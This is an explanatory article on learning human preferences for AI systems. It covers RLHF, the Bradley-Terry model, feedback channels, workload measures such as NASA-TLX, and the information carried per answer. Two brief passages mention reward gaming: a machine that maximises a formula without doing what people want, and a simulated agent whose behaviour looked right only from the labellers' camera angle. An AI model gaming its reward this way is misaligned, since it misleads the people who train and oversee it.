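# Human preference learning and the mental effort of giving feedback to AI systems

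## How systems learn preferences from people

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their answers about a system's behaviour. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. For example, no rule determines whether a robot has scrambled an egg well or which of two condolence letters is kinder, although most people can tell when they see the results. An engineer can try to approximate such a goal with a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but a machine that maximises the formula often scores well without doing what people want.

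The alternative is to ask people. Each request for feedback is a query, which includes whatever the person must watch or read before replying. The form of the reply, such as a rating or a choice between two options, is a feedback channel. The system uses many replies to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour by how well it fits the person's preferences, and then changes its behaviour to score higher. Researchers mostly call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward.

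### The learning loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, a movement with no obvious formula. The robot starts out moving more or less at random. A program cuts its trajectories (the recorded sequences of states and actions) into clips of one or two seconds and shows a person two of them. The person picks the clip that looks more like a backflip, marks the two as equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. A neural network called the reward model then adjusts its scores so that the preferred clips score higher. Reinforcement learning adjusts the robot's movements towards higher scores, and the program cuts new clips from these movements for the next query. These steps run at the same time, so the robot keeps practising while the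 person decides.

Hopper learned to flip repeatedly, landing upright each time, from 900 queries answered in less than an hour, or under four seconds per query. The researchers answered these queries themselves. For more standard tasks, they hired contractors, who averaged three to five seconds per query.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and showed the person the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This is a simple form of active querying, which means choosing each query based on what the system still needs to learn. On some tasks, it did worse than picking pairs at random.

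People need to keep giving comparisons throughout training, because as the system's behaviour changes, it reaches situations that no earlier answer covered. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

Chatbots are trained in much the same loop, but in larger batches. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's textbook, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Suppose a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish. The model writes two, a labeller reads both and picks the better one, and the reward model learns from many such choices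 to score any reply to any request. After a round of training, the improved chatbot writes the poems for the next round. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and the labeller's job stays the same.

### Feedback channels

A choice between two outputs is only one way to answer. These are the main channels, with an example of each.

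| Channel | Example |
|---|---|
| Rating | "Four out of five" for a chatbot's reply |
| Approval or disapproval | A thumbs-down for a crash landing |
| Pairwise comparison | "The left backflip is better" |
| Ranking | Five summaries in order from best to worst |
| Correction | A push that moves a robot arm away from a cup |
| Demonstration | A landing that the person steers by hand |
| Marking a part | A slider set around the best stretch of a landing |
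| Emergency stop | A press of the off switch before the arm reaches a vase |
| Free comment | "Good advice, but it buries the main point" |
| Unprompted reaction | A wince when the robot passes too close |

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) group kinds of feedback by what the person has to do: show (demonstrations), categorize (labels, thumbs up or down), sort (comparisons and rankings) or evaluate (corrections and marking the good parts). They also count the possible answers for each kind. A thumbs up or down allows two answers, as does a comparison of two items, while ranking five items allows 120 and marking any set of steps in a ten-step trajectory allows 1,024. Having more possible answers lets a person convey more information but also gives them more to work out, and Koppol and colleagues expected mental effort to rise with the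 number of answers.

Besides the number of options, the effort of giving feedback depends on whether people have something to compare an output with. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that someone who judges a single output must apply their own standard consistently from one query to the next. In a comparison, the other output serves as the standard.

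That advantage partly explains how the field developed. Early systems such as TAMER, from 2009, learned from rewards that a human trainer gave directly. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern approach to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed learning from judgements about which behaviour was better. The first methods handled small problems, such as simulated machines with four degrees of freedom. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, with human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and later work followed their design. They chose comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. This was a plausible observation from experience, but their formal test of scores against comparisons used simulated answers, so it could not show how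 much effort either kind of feedback takes a person. Researchers then applied comparisons to language models, and ChatGPT made the method widely known.

### From choices to rewards

A reward model produces numbers and a comparison produces only a choice, so the system needs a rule that connects them. The prevalent one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of outputs A and B, the probability that the person prefers A is

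P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, applied to beta (β) times the difference in reward. It gives one half when the rewards are equal. Beta represents choice consistency, or how reliably the person picks the option they value more. The person is equally likely to pick either option when beta is zero, and almost always picks the better one when beta is very large, even if the difference in reward is small.

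If reply A is worth 2.2 units more to a person than reply B, and beta is 1, the scaled difference is 2.2. Since exp(−2.2) is about 0.11, the probability of choosing A is 1/1.11, or 90%. Halving beta while the replies and the person's values stay the same reduces the scaled difference to 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the probability of choosing A falls to 75%, and the person picks the worse reply one time in four instead of one time in ten.

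To fit a reward model, the program runs this reasoning backwards. It searches for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and it charges itself a penalty for every answer equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it had given that answer. If it gave A a 90% chance and the person chose A, the penalty is about 0.1; if the person chose B, it is 2.3. (For a robot clip, the reward is the sum over all the moments in the clip.)

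Beta and the difference in reward enter the formula only as a product, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones. Many systems leave beta out, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everybody. Kaufmann and colleagues describe attempts to estimate it instead, for instance from calibration questions whose right answers the researchers already know, but most real tasks have no such questions, and there is still no practical method.

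A moderate beta can be useful. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a person who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the options. The rate of mistakes helps indicate how far apart the options are. A 75% preference, for example, points to a smaller gap than a 90% one.

The formula also underestimates error when the gap is wide. It implies that mistakes eventually vanish, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, whatever the clips show. This lowers the 90% in the example to 86% and keeps the figure from rising above 95%, however wide the gap.

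Neither adjustment helps with mistakes that all lean the same way. Kaufmann and colleagues recall a simulated agent that learned behaviour which looked right only from the camera angle the labellers had. Those labellers could have been perfectly consistent. The survey also cites psychological research suggesting that people often build their preferences while they answer, partly out of the wording and the order of the questions, in which case there is no fixed r(A) waiting for anyone to find it. (DPO has a parameter called beta as well. It limits how far training may move the chatbot from its starting point and has nothing to do with the person's consistency.)

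### Human labels beside model-made labels

People supplied nearly all preference labels in the first years of RLHF, but language models now supply a large share. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but show little systematic bias, while labels from language models have little noise but are systematically biased.

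In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine-made preference data at equal cost. They trained three open language models on either human comparisons, at an estimated $1.30 each, or machine-made ones, at one to two cents each. Most of the benefit of machine-made data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. On general helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it overtook the best machine-made result for two of the three models, and on summarisation it never caught up.

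This is good evidence about cheap, ordinary labels but weaker evidence about human judgement in general. The price comes from a single crowdwork project. A language model also judged which chatbot replies won. It agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, but this comparison covered just 50 pairs of replies or summaries per task, and the checkers agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries.

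Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that frontier AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Labelling is shifting towards a split between people and language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human-verified labels to guide language models that label on a much larger scale, and Lambert describes research in which people label the hard cases and machines label the bulk. If that pattern spreads, people will answer fewer queries, and those queries will be harder than average.

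### Cognitive load and burden

The price of a label is a poor guide to the mental effort it requires. Christiano and colleagues estimated that some 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. Lambert's figure per comparison is more than a hundred times that. Wages and markets account for part of the gap, but the task also varies, since one comparison can mean glancing at two short clips or carefully reading two essays.

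Burden here means the total time, mental effort, physical effort and frustration that giving feedback involves. Cognitive load is a narrower term for the share of a person's working memory that a task occupies. Working memory is the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. For example, someone who compares two clips one after the other has to keep the first in mind while watching the second. Koppol and colleagues draw on psychological research that found people become easier to distract and perform worse as load rises. Researchers measure load with methods such as workload questionnaires and reaction-time tests.

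Much of the theory leaves out the mental effort of giving feedback. In the standard formal account, which Kaufmann and colleagues set out, the learning system sends its queries to an "oracle". Koppol and colleagues object that a person, unlike an oracle, is not a source whose data is always equally accessible. They propose treating the person as another agent in the system, with limits of their own.

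Algorithms designed for an oracle count queries, but the number of queries can be a very poor measure of the human time required. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments that asked people to judge whole trajectories, yet used less than ten times as much human time because their clips were so short. Conversely, a method that halves the number of queries but makes each one take three times as long requires 50% more human time, even though it would look more efficient on a chart that plots results against the number of queries.

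The count also doesn't reflect changes in the quality of the answers. A run of difficult queries can cause fatigue, a decline in the willingness or ability to answer carefully as a session goes on. If fatigue lowers the person's beta from 1 to 0.5, their choices between the two replies in the earlier example go from 90% consistent to 75%. A program that still assumes a beta of 1 can account for the new answers only by shrinking its estimate of the gap between the replies from 2.2 to 1.1. It wrongly infers that the person cares half as much about the difference. It also needs more answers from the already tired person to be equally sure which reply is better.

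## How the effort of giving feedback is measured

Researchers can't observe mental effort directly, so they infer it by asking people how hard they worked or by timing their responses. The two methods sometimes give opposite results for the same task.

### NASA-TLX

The most widely used measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988 to assess pilots in automated aircraft. People rate a task on six scales, either during the task or right afterwards.

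| Scale | What the person rates | What might raise it in a feedback task |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | Two long essays with different faults |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, controlling | Guiding a robot arm by hand |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | A new clip every few seconds |
| Performance | How successful they think they were | Doubt about whether the choices were right |
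| Effort | How hard they worked to do as well as they did | Rereading both essays to be sure |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | A slider that keeps slipping |

Each scale goes from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Five of the scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high mark means the person thinks they did badly. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a review of the questionnaire's use in human-computer interaction research, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) warn that this reversal invites accidental errors.

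In the original procedure, the person also picks the scale in each of the 15 possible pairs that matters more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average. Suppose that after comparing long essays, someone gives 80 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 40 for temporal demand, 30 for performance, 70 for effort and 45 for frustration. The plain average is 45. If they picked mental demand five times, effort four times, frustration three times, temporal demand twice, performance once and physical demand never, the weighted score is 62.

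Many researchers skip the weights and use the plain average, known as Raw TLX. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which compared Raw TLX with the weighted version. Raw TLX was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Babaei and colleagues object that the weights have an arbitrary range, since anyone who answers the paired comparisons consistently gives their top scale a third of the total weight and their bottom scale none. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that the weights provide extra insight and place a reasonable burden on participants.

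A single workload score, weighted or not, doesn't show which kinds of demand produced it. If the essay reader's ratings for mental and physical demand were swapped, the plain average would still be 45, even though the job would now be more physical than mental. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered comparison queries about a robot rated physical demand at 3.8, while people who corrected a robot by moving it with their hands rated it at 31.7. Overall workload was also lower for the queries, but in a plain average, the 28-point gap in physical demand would by itself lower the total by almost five points. The researchers found no evidence that the queries took more mental effort. The two groups had 12 people each and took part in separate experiments, so differences between the people or the sessions may explain some of the gap.

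A score on its own is also hard to interpret. Hart doubted that anyone could yet set a general threshold above which workload is too high, because people judge a task against what they have just done. Approving or disapproving of single clips probably feels easier after an hour of ranking essays than before it. Babaei and colleagues cite two groups of people who only waited but still scored 12.0 and 14.8 out of 100. They also cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises. If so, a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Boredom can also raise workload. Hart notes that watching for rare events can be extremely taxing even though it looks undemanding, so a long run of obvious comparisons may be more tiring than a designer expects.

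Researchers still dispute how good the NASA-TLX is. Hart, reviewing her own questionnaire, judged that it reliably detects the differences experimenters care about. In its entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction, gives the questionnaire 38% on a checklist of good practice, partly because the original report included no measure of reliability. Babaei and colleagues tested NASA-TLX and a newer workload questionnaire in an experiment, and found little evidence that the two measured the same thing or that either could detect the differences that matter in computer tasks. Hart's review can't settle the dispute because, as she acknowledges, when scores don't differ it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire missed a difference or there was none.

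Studies of preference learning often modify the questionnaire as well. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of behaviour and then filled in NASA-TLX on a scale from 1 to 7. Their scores can't be directly compared with the average of 42 out of 100 that Babaei and colleagues quote from a review of 556 papers. With only eight people, only large differences would be distinguishable from chance.

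### The Paas scale

In 1992, the psychologist Fred Paas introduced a way to measure mental effort with one question. People rate how much mental effort they invested in a task from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high), with 5 meaning neither low nor high. Answering takes seconds, so researchers can ask the question after every query. Universität Duisburg-Essen gives the scale's retest reliability as 0.90, where 1 would mean that people's scores on two occasions were perfectly correlated.

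Effort invested is different from difficulty. Someone who gives up on an impossible comparison and picks at random has invested very little effort, and can honestly rate that effort as 2.

Effort ratings also depend on when people are asked for them. *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* (van Gog, Kirschner and colleagues, 2012) reports four experiments in which secondary-school students worked on puzzles about days of the week, some simple (if yesterday was Tuesday, what day is tomorrow?) and some convoluted. Students who rated their effort right after each of six puzzles gave an average rating of 3.75, while those who rated the whole set once at the end gave an average of 5.23. The second figure is close to the 5.47 that the first group gave the hard puzzles alone. When the same students gave both kinds of rating, the gap was smaller, at 3.99 against 4.87.

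People may rate their effort higher at the end of a series than they do on average after each item because they remember the hard items and forget the easy ones. Consistent with this, Schmeck, Opfermann and colleagues found that the hardest problems best predicted delayed ratings of effort, whereas delayed ratings of interest and motivation matched the average of the immediate ones. But van Gog and colleagues found a gap even when all six puzzles were hard (5.46 on average, 6.00 at the end), and none when all six were simple. Students who knew beforehand that they would rate their effort gave lower ratings at the end. The researchers suggest that people may judge the series as one long task.

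Babaei and colleagues describe a framework that separates peak workload, average workload and accumulated workload, which is the average multiplied by the time spent. A single rating given after fifty comparisons mixes the three in unknown proportions. Removing the hardest queries would reduce the peak, while asking fewer queries might be enough to reduce the accumulated workload.

### Reaction time, response time and confidence

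A secondary task measures mental load without asking people to rate it. While people answer queries, they also do a simple task, such as pressing a key whenever a circle changes colour. The more working memory a query takes up, the slower they should be to press the key.

Measuring effort by reaction time on an extra task works best for comparing tasks that use the same senses and movements. Babaei and colleagues describe the theory that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources, which is why a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. Watching for a circle on a screen interferes much less with listening to a voice assistant than with watching clips, so reaction times could differ even if both jobs took equal thought. The extra task also adds some mental load.

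Response time is easier to collect because software can record it automatically. But the clock usually starts when the query appears, so the recorded time includes watching or reading as well as deciding. Two ten-second clips played in turn add 20 seconds. A fast answer can mean that the choice was obvious or that the person has stopped looking, and response times that fall over a session can reflect practice as well as carelessness.

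Confidence ratings measure how sure people feel, which may not match how often they are right. The labellers who approved of behaviour that looked right only from their camera angle may have felt quite certain. Usability questions measure whether people find a method easy or needlessly complicated. Many come from the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke published in 1996. A badly placed button can make a query less usable even if answering it takes almost no thought.

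### Four types of feedback compared

Koppol and colleagues used nearly all these measures in one experiment. They divide feedback into showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating, based on four features. Query size is the number of actions in the material the person must judge. Response size is the number of actions in the person's reply. Intervention options are the ways of singling out parts of the query to respond to, and response choices are all the possible replies. The table applies their formulas to a ten-step landing in which the pilot has four controls available at each step.

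| Type | Example | Query size | Response size | Intervention options | Response choices |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Showing | Fly the landing yourself | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Categorizing | Thumbs up or down for one landing | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two landings | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluating | Mark the good steps in one landing | 10 | 0 to 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

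Koppol and colleagues recruited 150 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed data from the 144 who completed the study properly. Of these, 72 worked with a lunar-lander game and 72 with image captions. Each person used all four types of feedback in their task and answered five questions for each type. The order of the types varied across participants.

In the lander task, people flew the lander with four keys, gave a thumbs up or down to a video of a landing, chose the better of two videos, or used a double-ended slider to mark the best part of a video. In the image task, they typed a one-word caption, approved or rejected a caption, chose between two captions, or marked the parts of the image that best justified a caption. They also pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink and rated their confidence in each answer. After each block of five questions, they rated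 their mental effort on a nine-point scale and answered one NASA-TLX question (on frustration) and three usability questions.

| Measure | Lunar lander | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental effort | Evaluating highest; sorting above categorizing | Evaluating highest |
| Response time | Evaluating longest; sorting longer than showing and categorizing | Evaluating longest |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for showing and categorizing than for sorting and evaluating | Showing highest, then categorizing |
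| Frustration, complexity, ease of use | Evaluating worst | Evaluating worst |
| Reaction to the circle | Slower in showing than in categorizing | Fastest in evaluating |
| Order of preference | Showing, sorting, categorizing, evaluating | Categorizing, sorting, showing, evaluating |

In both tasks, people found marking the good part of an output the hardest, slowest and most frustrating type of feedback. Comparisons, which the field adopted partly because they seemed easy, took more effort and time than a thumbs up or down in the lander task, though some of that time must have been spent watching the second video. People in that task still preferred comparisons to thumbs, so the type of feedback people like best isn't always the one that takes the least effort.

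Demonstrations were easier than Koppol and colleagues had expected. This type of feedback had by far the most response choices, yet it was among the easiest to use. The researchers suggest that people take shortcuts. A player steers by reacting to the lander and doesn't weigh up a million possible flights. The result for the slider also suggests that the number of choices is a weak measure of effort. The slider marks one continuous stretch, so it allows only 55 different answers over ten steps, far fewer than the 1,024 in the general formula, but people still found it the hardest type to use.

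These demonstrations were also unusually light, since people either played a keyboard game or typed a single word. The result may not apply to demonstrations in general, because some are physically demanding, such as guiding a real robot by hand in *Asking Smarter Questions*.

Koppol and colleagues asked people to rate how much mental effort each type *demanded*, whereas Paas's scale measures the effort people invested. They also asked only once per block, so some ratings came late. If late ratings overstate the effort of hard tasks more than that of easy ones, as van Gog and colleagues found, the true gap between evaluating and the other types may be smaller than it looks, although the order probably holds. The overall test statistics printed for these ratings don't match the significance levels beside them and look like misprints, so the comparisons between pairs of types are better evidence.

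Koppol and colleagues compared types of feedback. They didn't compare early answers with late ones, so their experiment doesn't show how load changes over a session, although later work implies that it does. They varied the order of the types, which spreads any tiredness evenly across them and makes the comparison fairer but doesn't measure fatigue.

### When the measures conflict

In the image task, people rated marking parts of an image as the hardest type of feedback, but they reacted fastest to the circle while doing it. If slower reactions indicate higher mental load, the reaction times suggest it was the least demanding type.

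Koppol and colleagues suggest that longer tasks gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle. Someone who spends a while marking parts of a picture has idle moments to notice a colour change, while someone giving a thumbs up may have to respond to the change at the same time. The researchers didn't test this explanation. It is plausible for the images but fits the lander task less well, because evaluating took longest there too but didn't produce reliably faster reactions than the other types of feedback.

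A smaller conflict appears in the lander results, where people rated showing as easier than evaluating but reacted more slowly while showing than while categorizing. This is probably because they were already steering with the keyboard and watching the lander, which left their hands and eyes less free for the circle. A slow key press shows that two activities compete, but they may be competing for the hands or eyes rather than for thought.

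Earlier psychological research had found similar disagreements between ratings and reaction times. Babaei and colleagues consider the possibility that mental workload isn't a single thing, citing a review that found 68 definitions of it. If it were a single quantity, making a task harder should shift every good measure of it in the same direction, and in many studies it doesn't. On this view, effort ratings and reaction times measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. For someone choosing a feedback channel, reports of effort and frustration probably matter more, because they bear on whether people will put up with the task. Reaction time is better for detecting when the task leaves little attention for anything else, such as keeping clear of a moving robot.

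### Effort and what the system learned

Koppol and colleagues measured performance by time and confidence. They didn't train a system on the answers, so a designer can't tell from their results whether marking good parts is worth the extra effort.

Which type of feedback takes less effort overall depends on how many answers the system needs. Suppose a comparison takes five seconds and people rate its effort at 3, while a correction takes 30 seconds and is rated 6. If the system learns equally well from 200 comparisons or 20 corrections, the comparisons take almost 17 minutes and the corrections take ten, so the session is shorter with corrections even though each one is harder. A sound study therefore reports effort per query, effort over the whole session and the quality of what the system learned. Session effort should be measured directly rather than estimated by multiplying the average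 rating by the number of queries, since the steps on a rating scale may not be equal and people may tire.

Some recent experiments measure both how well a system learns people's preferences and how much work people report. *CRED* (2026) tests a method of generating comparison queries. In its tabletop task, the rewards inferred from people's answers had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended rewards, against 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. Participants also reported a lower median workload, 1.83 against 2.67 and 2.33, but ratings within each group varied by more than these differences, so the saving in effort is less certain than the gain in accuracy. The task instructions told participants what to prefer, which let the researchers check the inferred rewards against a known answer but left out the effort of deciding what one prefers.

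In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), every participant gave three demonstrations per task under each method, so no method could look better merely by using more demonstrations. The researchers fitted a separate reward function for each participant, method and task, and scored the behaviour it selected. They also collected NASA-TLX ratings after each method.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 robot studies with real participants, half of which had fewer than 25 people. Eight counted the pieces of feedback they collected, five measured cognitive load (usually with NASA-TLX), and two checked whether the feedback was correct. Only one measured both cognitive load and correctness.

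## How much one answer tells the system

Whether a harder question is worth the extra effort depends on how much its answer reduces the system's uncertainty about what the person wants. Information theory measures that reduction in bits.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a system is considering eight equally likely possibilities, three such answers single out one, since each halves the number left. Learning which of the eight is true gives log2 8 = 3 bits. An outcome with probability p gives −log2(p) bits, so an answer that the system expected with 90% probability gives 0.15 bits, while one that it expected with 10% probability gives 3.32.

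Entropy is the average of these amounts, each weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p × log2(p)

Entropy measures uncertainty. Suppose a system doesn't know whether a person wants a robot to hurry or to take care. If the system considers both equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives one a 90% probability and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the entropy before an answer minus the average entropy after it. If R is what the person wants and A is the answer, then

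I(R; A) = H(R) − H(R | A)

where the bar means "given". In preference learning, this quantity is the information gain of a query. The theory goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, who wanted to know how noise affects what a communication channel can carry.

The same quantity also equals H(A) − H(A | R), which is the uncertainty about which answer will come minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew the person's preferences. That remaining uncertainty is noise and can't be negative, so an answer never gives more than H(A) bits. H(A) is largest when all k possible answers are equally likely, and then it equals log2 k.

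### The ceiling for each channel

| Answer | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison with an "equally good" option | 3 | 1.58 |
| Five-point rating | 5 | 2.32 |
| Ranking of four items | 24 | 4.58 |
| Slider around one stretch of a ten-step landing | 55 | 5.78 |
| Demonstration of a ten-step landing with four controls | 1,048,576 | 20 |

A ranking of N items has N! possible answers. Four items can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so one ranking gives at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Four items also form six pairs, but the maximum is less than six bits because some comparisons follow from others.

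Real answers usually give less information than these maximums because people use some answers more often than others. If a rater gives 45% fours, 40% fives, 10% threes, 3% twos and 2% ones, the entropy of a rating is 1.64 bits instead of 2.32. A comparison whose answer the system can already predict with 90% confidence gives at most 0.47 bits.

Offering more answer options raises the maximum information an answer can carry, but the extra information may not be useful. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties when it calculates how many comparisons a researcher needs to tell which of two generative models people prefer. It argues that including ties can only lower the useful information per judgement, because a tie doesn't favour either model. A tie is more useful for a reward model, because it suggests that the gap between two outputs is small.

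A user study in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) tested two ways for people to indicate which robot movement they preferred. One was an ordinary comparison with an "about equal" option, and the other was a finer scale for how strongly they preferred one movement over another. The rewards learned from the two methods did not differ significantly, and people found the comparisons slightly but consistently easier. However, the thesis also reports a significant quantitative advantage for the scale.

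### The cost of errors

Suppose two outputs are equally likely to be the better one, and a person picks correctly 90% of the time. After the person answers, the chosen output has a 90% probability of being better. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the answer provides 0.53 bits of information. If the person is right 75% of the time, the remaining entropy is 0.81 bits and the answer provides only 0.19. An answer provides 0.03 bits at 60% accuracy and none at 50%.

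The system therefore needs about 2.8 times as many answers at 75% accuracy as at 90%. In the earlier example, fatigue halved beta from 1 to 0.5 and lowered accuracy from 90% to 75%, so halving the person's consistency removed almost two-thirds of the information in each answer.

The ratio is a little worse if the system keeps asking about the same pair. Each answer with a 75% chance of being right multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen option by three, so one option must be two answers ahead to reach odds of nine to one, or 90% certainty. Because some answers disagree, reaching that lead takes 3.2 answers on average.

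Errors reduce the information in ratings and rankings too. If all five scores are equally likely to be right, and a rater gives the right score 60% of the time and is otherwise one point off, each rating carries 1.09 bits, less than half the maximum. If someone ranks four items correctly 60% of the time and otherwise swaps two neighbours, the ranking carries 2.98 bits.

### Bits per minute

Dividing the information in an answer by the time it takes to give can change which channel looks best. Suppose each clip lasts ten seconds, and people take five seconds to decide on a rating or a comparison and 20 seconds on a ranking of four. The last column uses the error rates above, with 90% of comparisons correct.

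| Answer | Time | Ceiling per minute | With errors, per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparison | 25 seconds | 2.4 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Five-point rating | 15 seconds | 9.3 bits | 4.4 bits |
| Ranking of four | 60 seconds | 4.6 bits | 3.0 bits |

Ratings do better here largely because the person watches just one clip. But the error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the rater's standard stays the same throughout the session.

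The length of the clips can matter more than the channel. At four seconds per query, close to the pace of the Hopper experiment, comparisons that are 90% correct give 8 bits per minute. The experiment's 900 answers could have carried at most 900 bits, about as much as 112 characters in a plain text file.

### Putting 18 options in order

Suppose a person has to compare 18 ways for a robot to hand over a cup. There are 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 possible pairs, which would take about 64 minutes at 25 seconds each.

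Choosing the pairs well takes far fewer comparisons. The 18 options have 18!, or about 6.4 quadrillion, possible orders, and log2 18! is 52.5. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so guaranteeing a full order takes at least 53 error-free comparisons. In *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, Stober and Weiß (2022) proved by exhaustive computer search that the minimum is actually 54, which a sorting method from 1959 achieves. Those 54 comparisons would take about 23 minutes.

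Finding only the best of the 18 options takes 17 comparisons, or seven minutes, because every other option has to lose at least once and each comparison produces one loser. Identifying the best option takes only log2 18 = 4.17 bits of information, so most of the information in these comparisons is about other parts of the order. The first comparison gives a full bit about the order but only 0.11 bits about which option is best.

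These totals assume that the person never makes a mistake, never likes two options equally and doesn't change their mind. They also assume transitive preferences, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Without transitivity, the system couldn't infer any answer from the others, so it would have to ask about all 153 pairs.

Such a plan needs all 54 answers to be right. If each is right 90% of the time, the chance of that is 0.3%. To become practically certain of the order at that accuracy, the system would need at least 99 answers (52.5 / 0.53). At 75% accuracy, it would need at least 279, more than one for every pair. These figures are optimistic, because people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value, and a full order requires many such comparisons.

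Most preference learning systems don't need a full ranking of the options. If the reward depends on a few features, such as a robot's speed and its distance from a person, the system can use comparisons of some pairs to infer preferences between many others.

### One formula for all channels

To calculate the information in an answer, the system needs to know how probable each answer would be under each possible reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one formula that covers many channels. They treat any feedback as a noisy choice from the set of responses the person could have given:

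P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the response the person gave, and the sum runs over every possible response c′. The grounding function ψ translates a response into behaviour, because the reward r applies only to behaviour. As before, beta represents how consistently the person chooses.

| Channel | Possible responses | Behaviour that each response stands for |
|---|---|---|
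| Comparison | Either clip | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could show | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Staying put or carrying on |
| Approval or disapproval | Thumbs up or down | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
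| Instruction | Every instruction the person might give | An average over all trajectories that fit it |

With two clips, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The formula is most useful for responses that don't look like choices. Someone who turns a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was probably better than whatever it was about to do. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. The robot can infer this because the formula includes the instructions the person didn't give.

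However, the system often has to guess what else the person could have done. Suppose a person can reach only the left side of a robot arm. A system that assumes they could have pushed from any side may mistake the limits of their reach for a preference.

Ratings don't fit the formula as well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats every score for a clip as standing for that same clip, so the choice formula alone would make all scores equally probable. The system therefore needs another rule to connect scores to rewards.

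Jeon and colleagues combine channels by multiplying the probabilities of the separate responses, with a different beta for each if necessary. This assumes that errors in different answers are independent once the reward is fixed. Fatigue undermines that assumption because it tends to cluster errors late in the session.

### How consistency changes the best channel

Jeon and colleagues also simulated a system that could ask for either demonstrations or comparisons, although the simulated people it asked never made mistakes. Demonstrations were more useful at first, when the system knew little, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning.

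In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops at different values of beta in a simulated grid of coloured tiles. They always used the most informative query of each kind. Even when all three kinds of feedback had the same beta, demonstrations were the most informative only when beta was high, meaning people were highly consistent. At low beta, comparisons gave more information than demonstrations.

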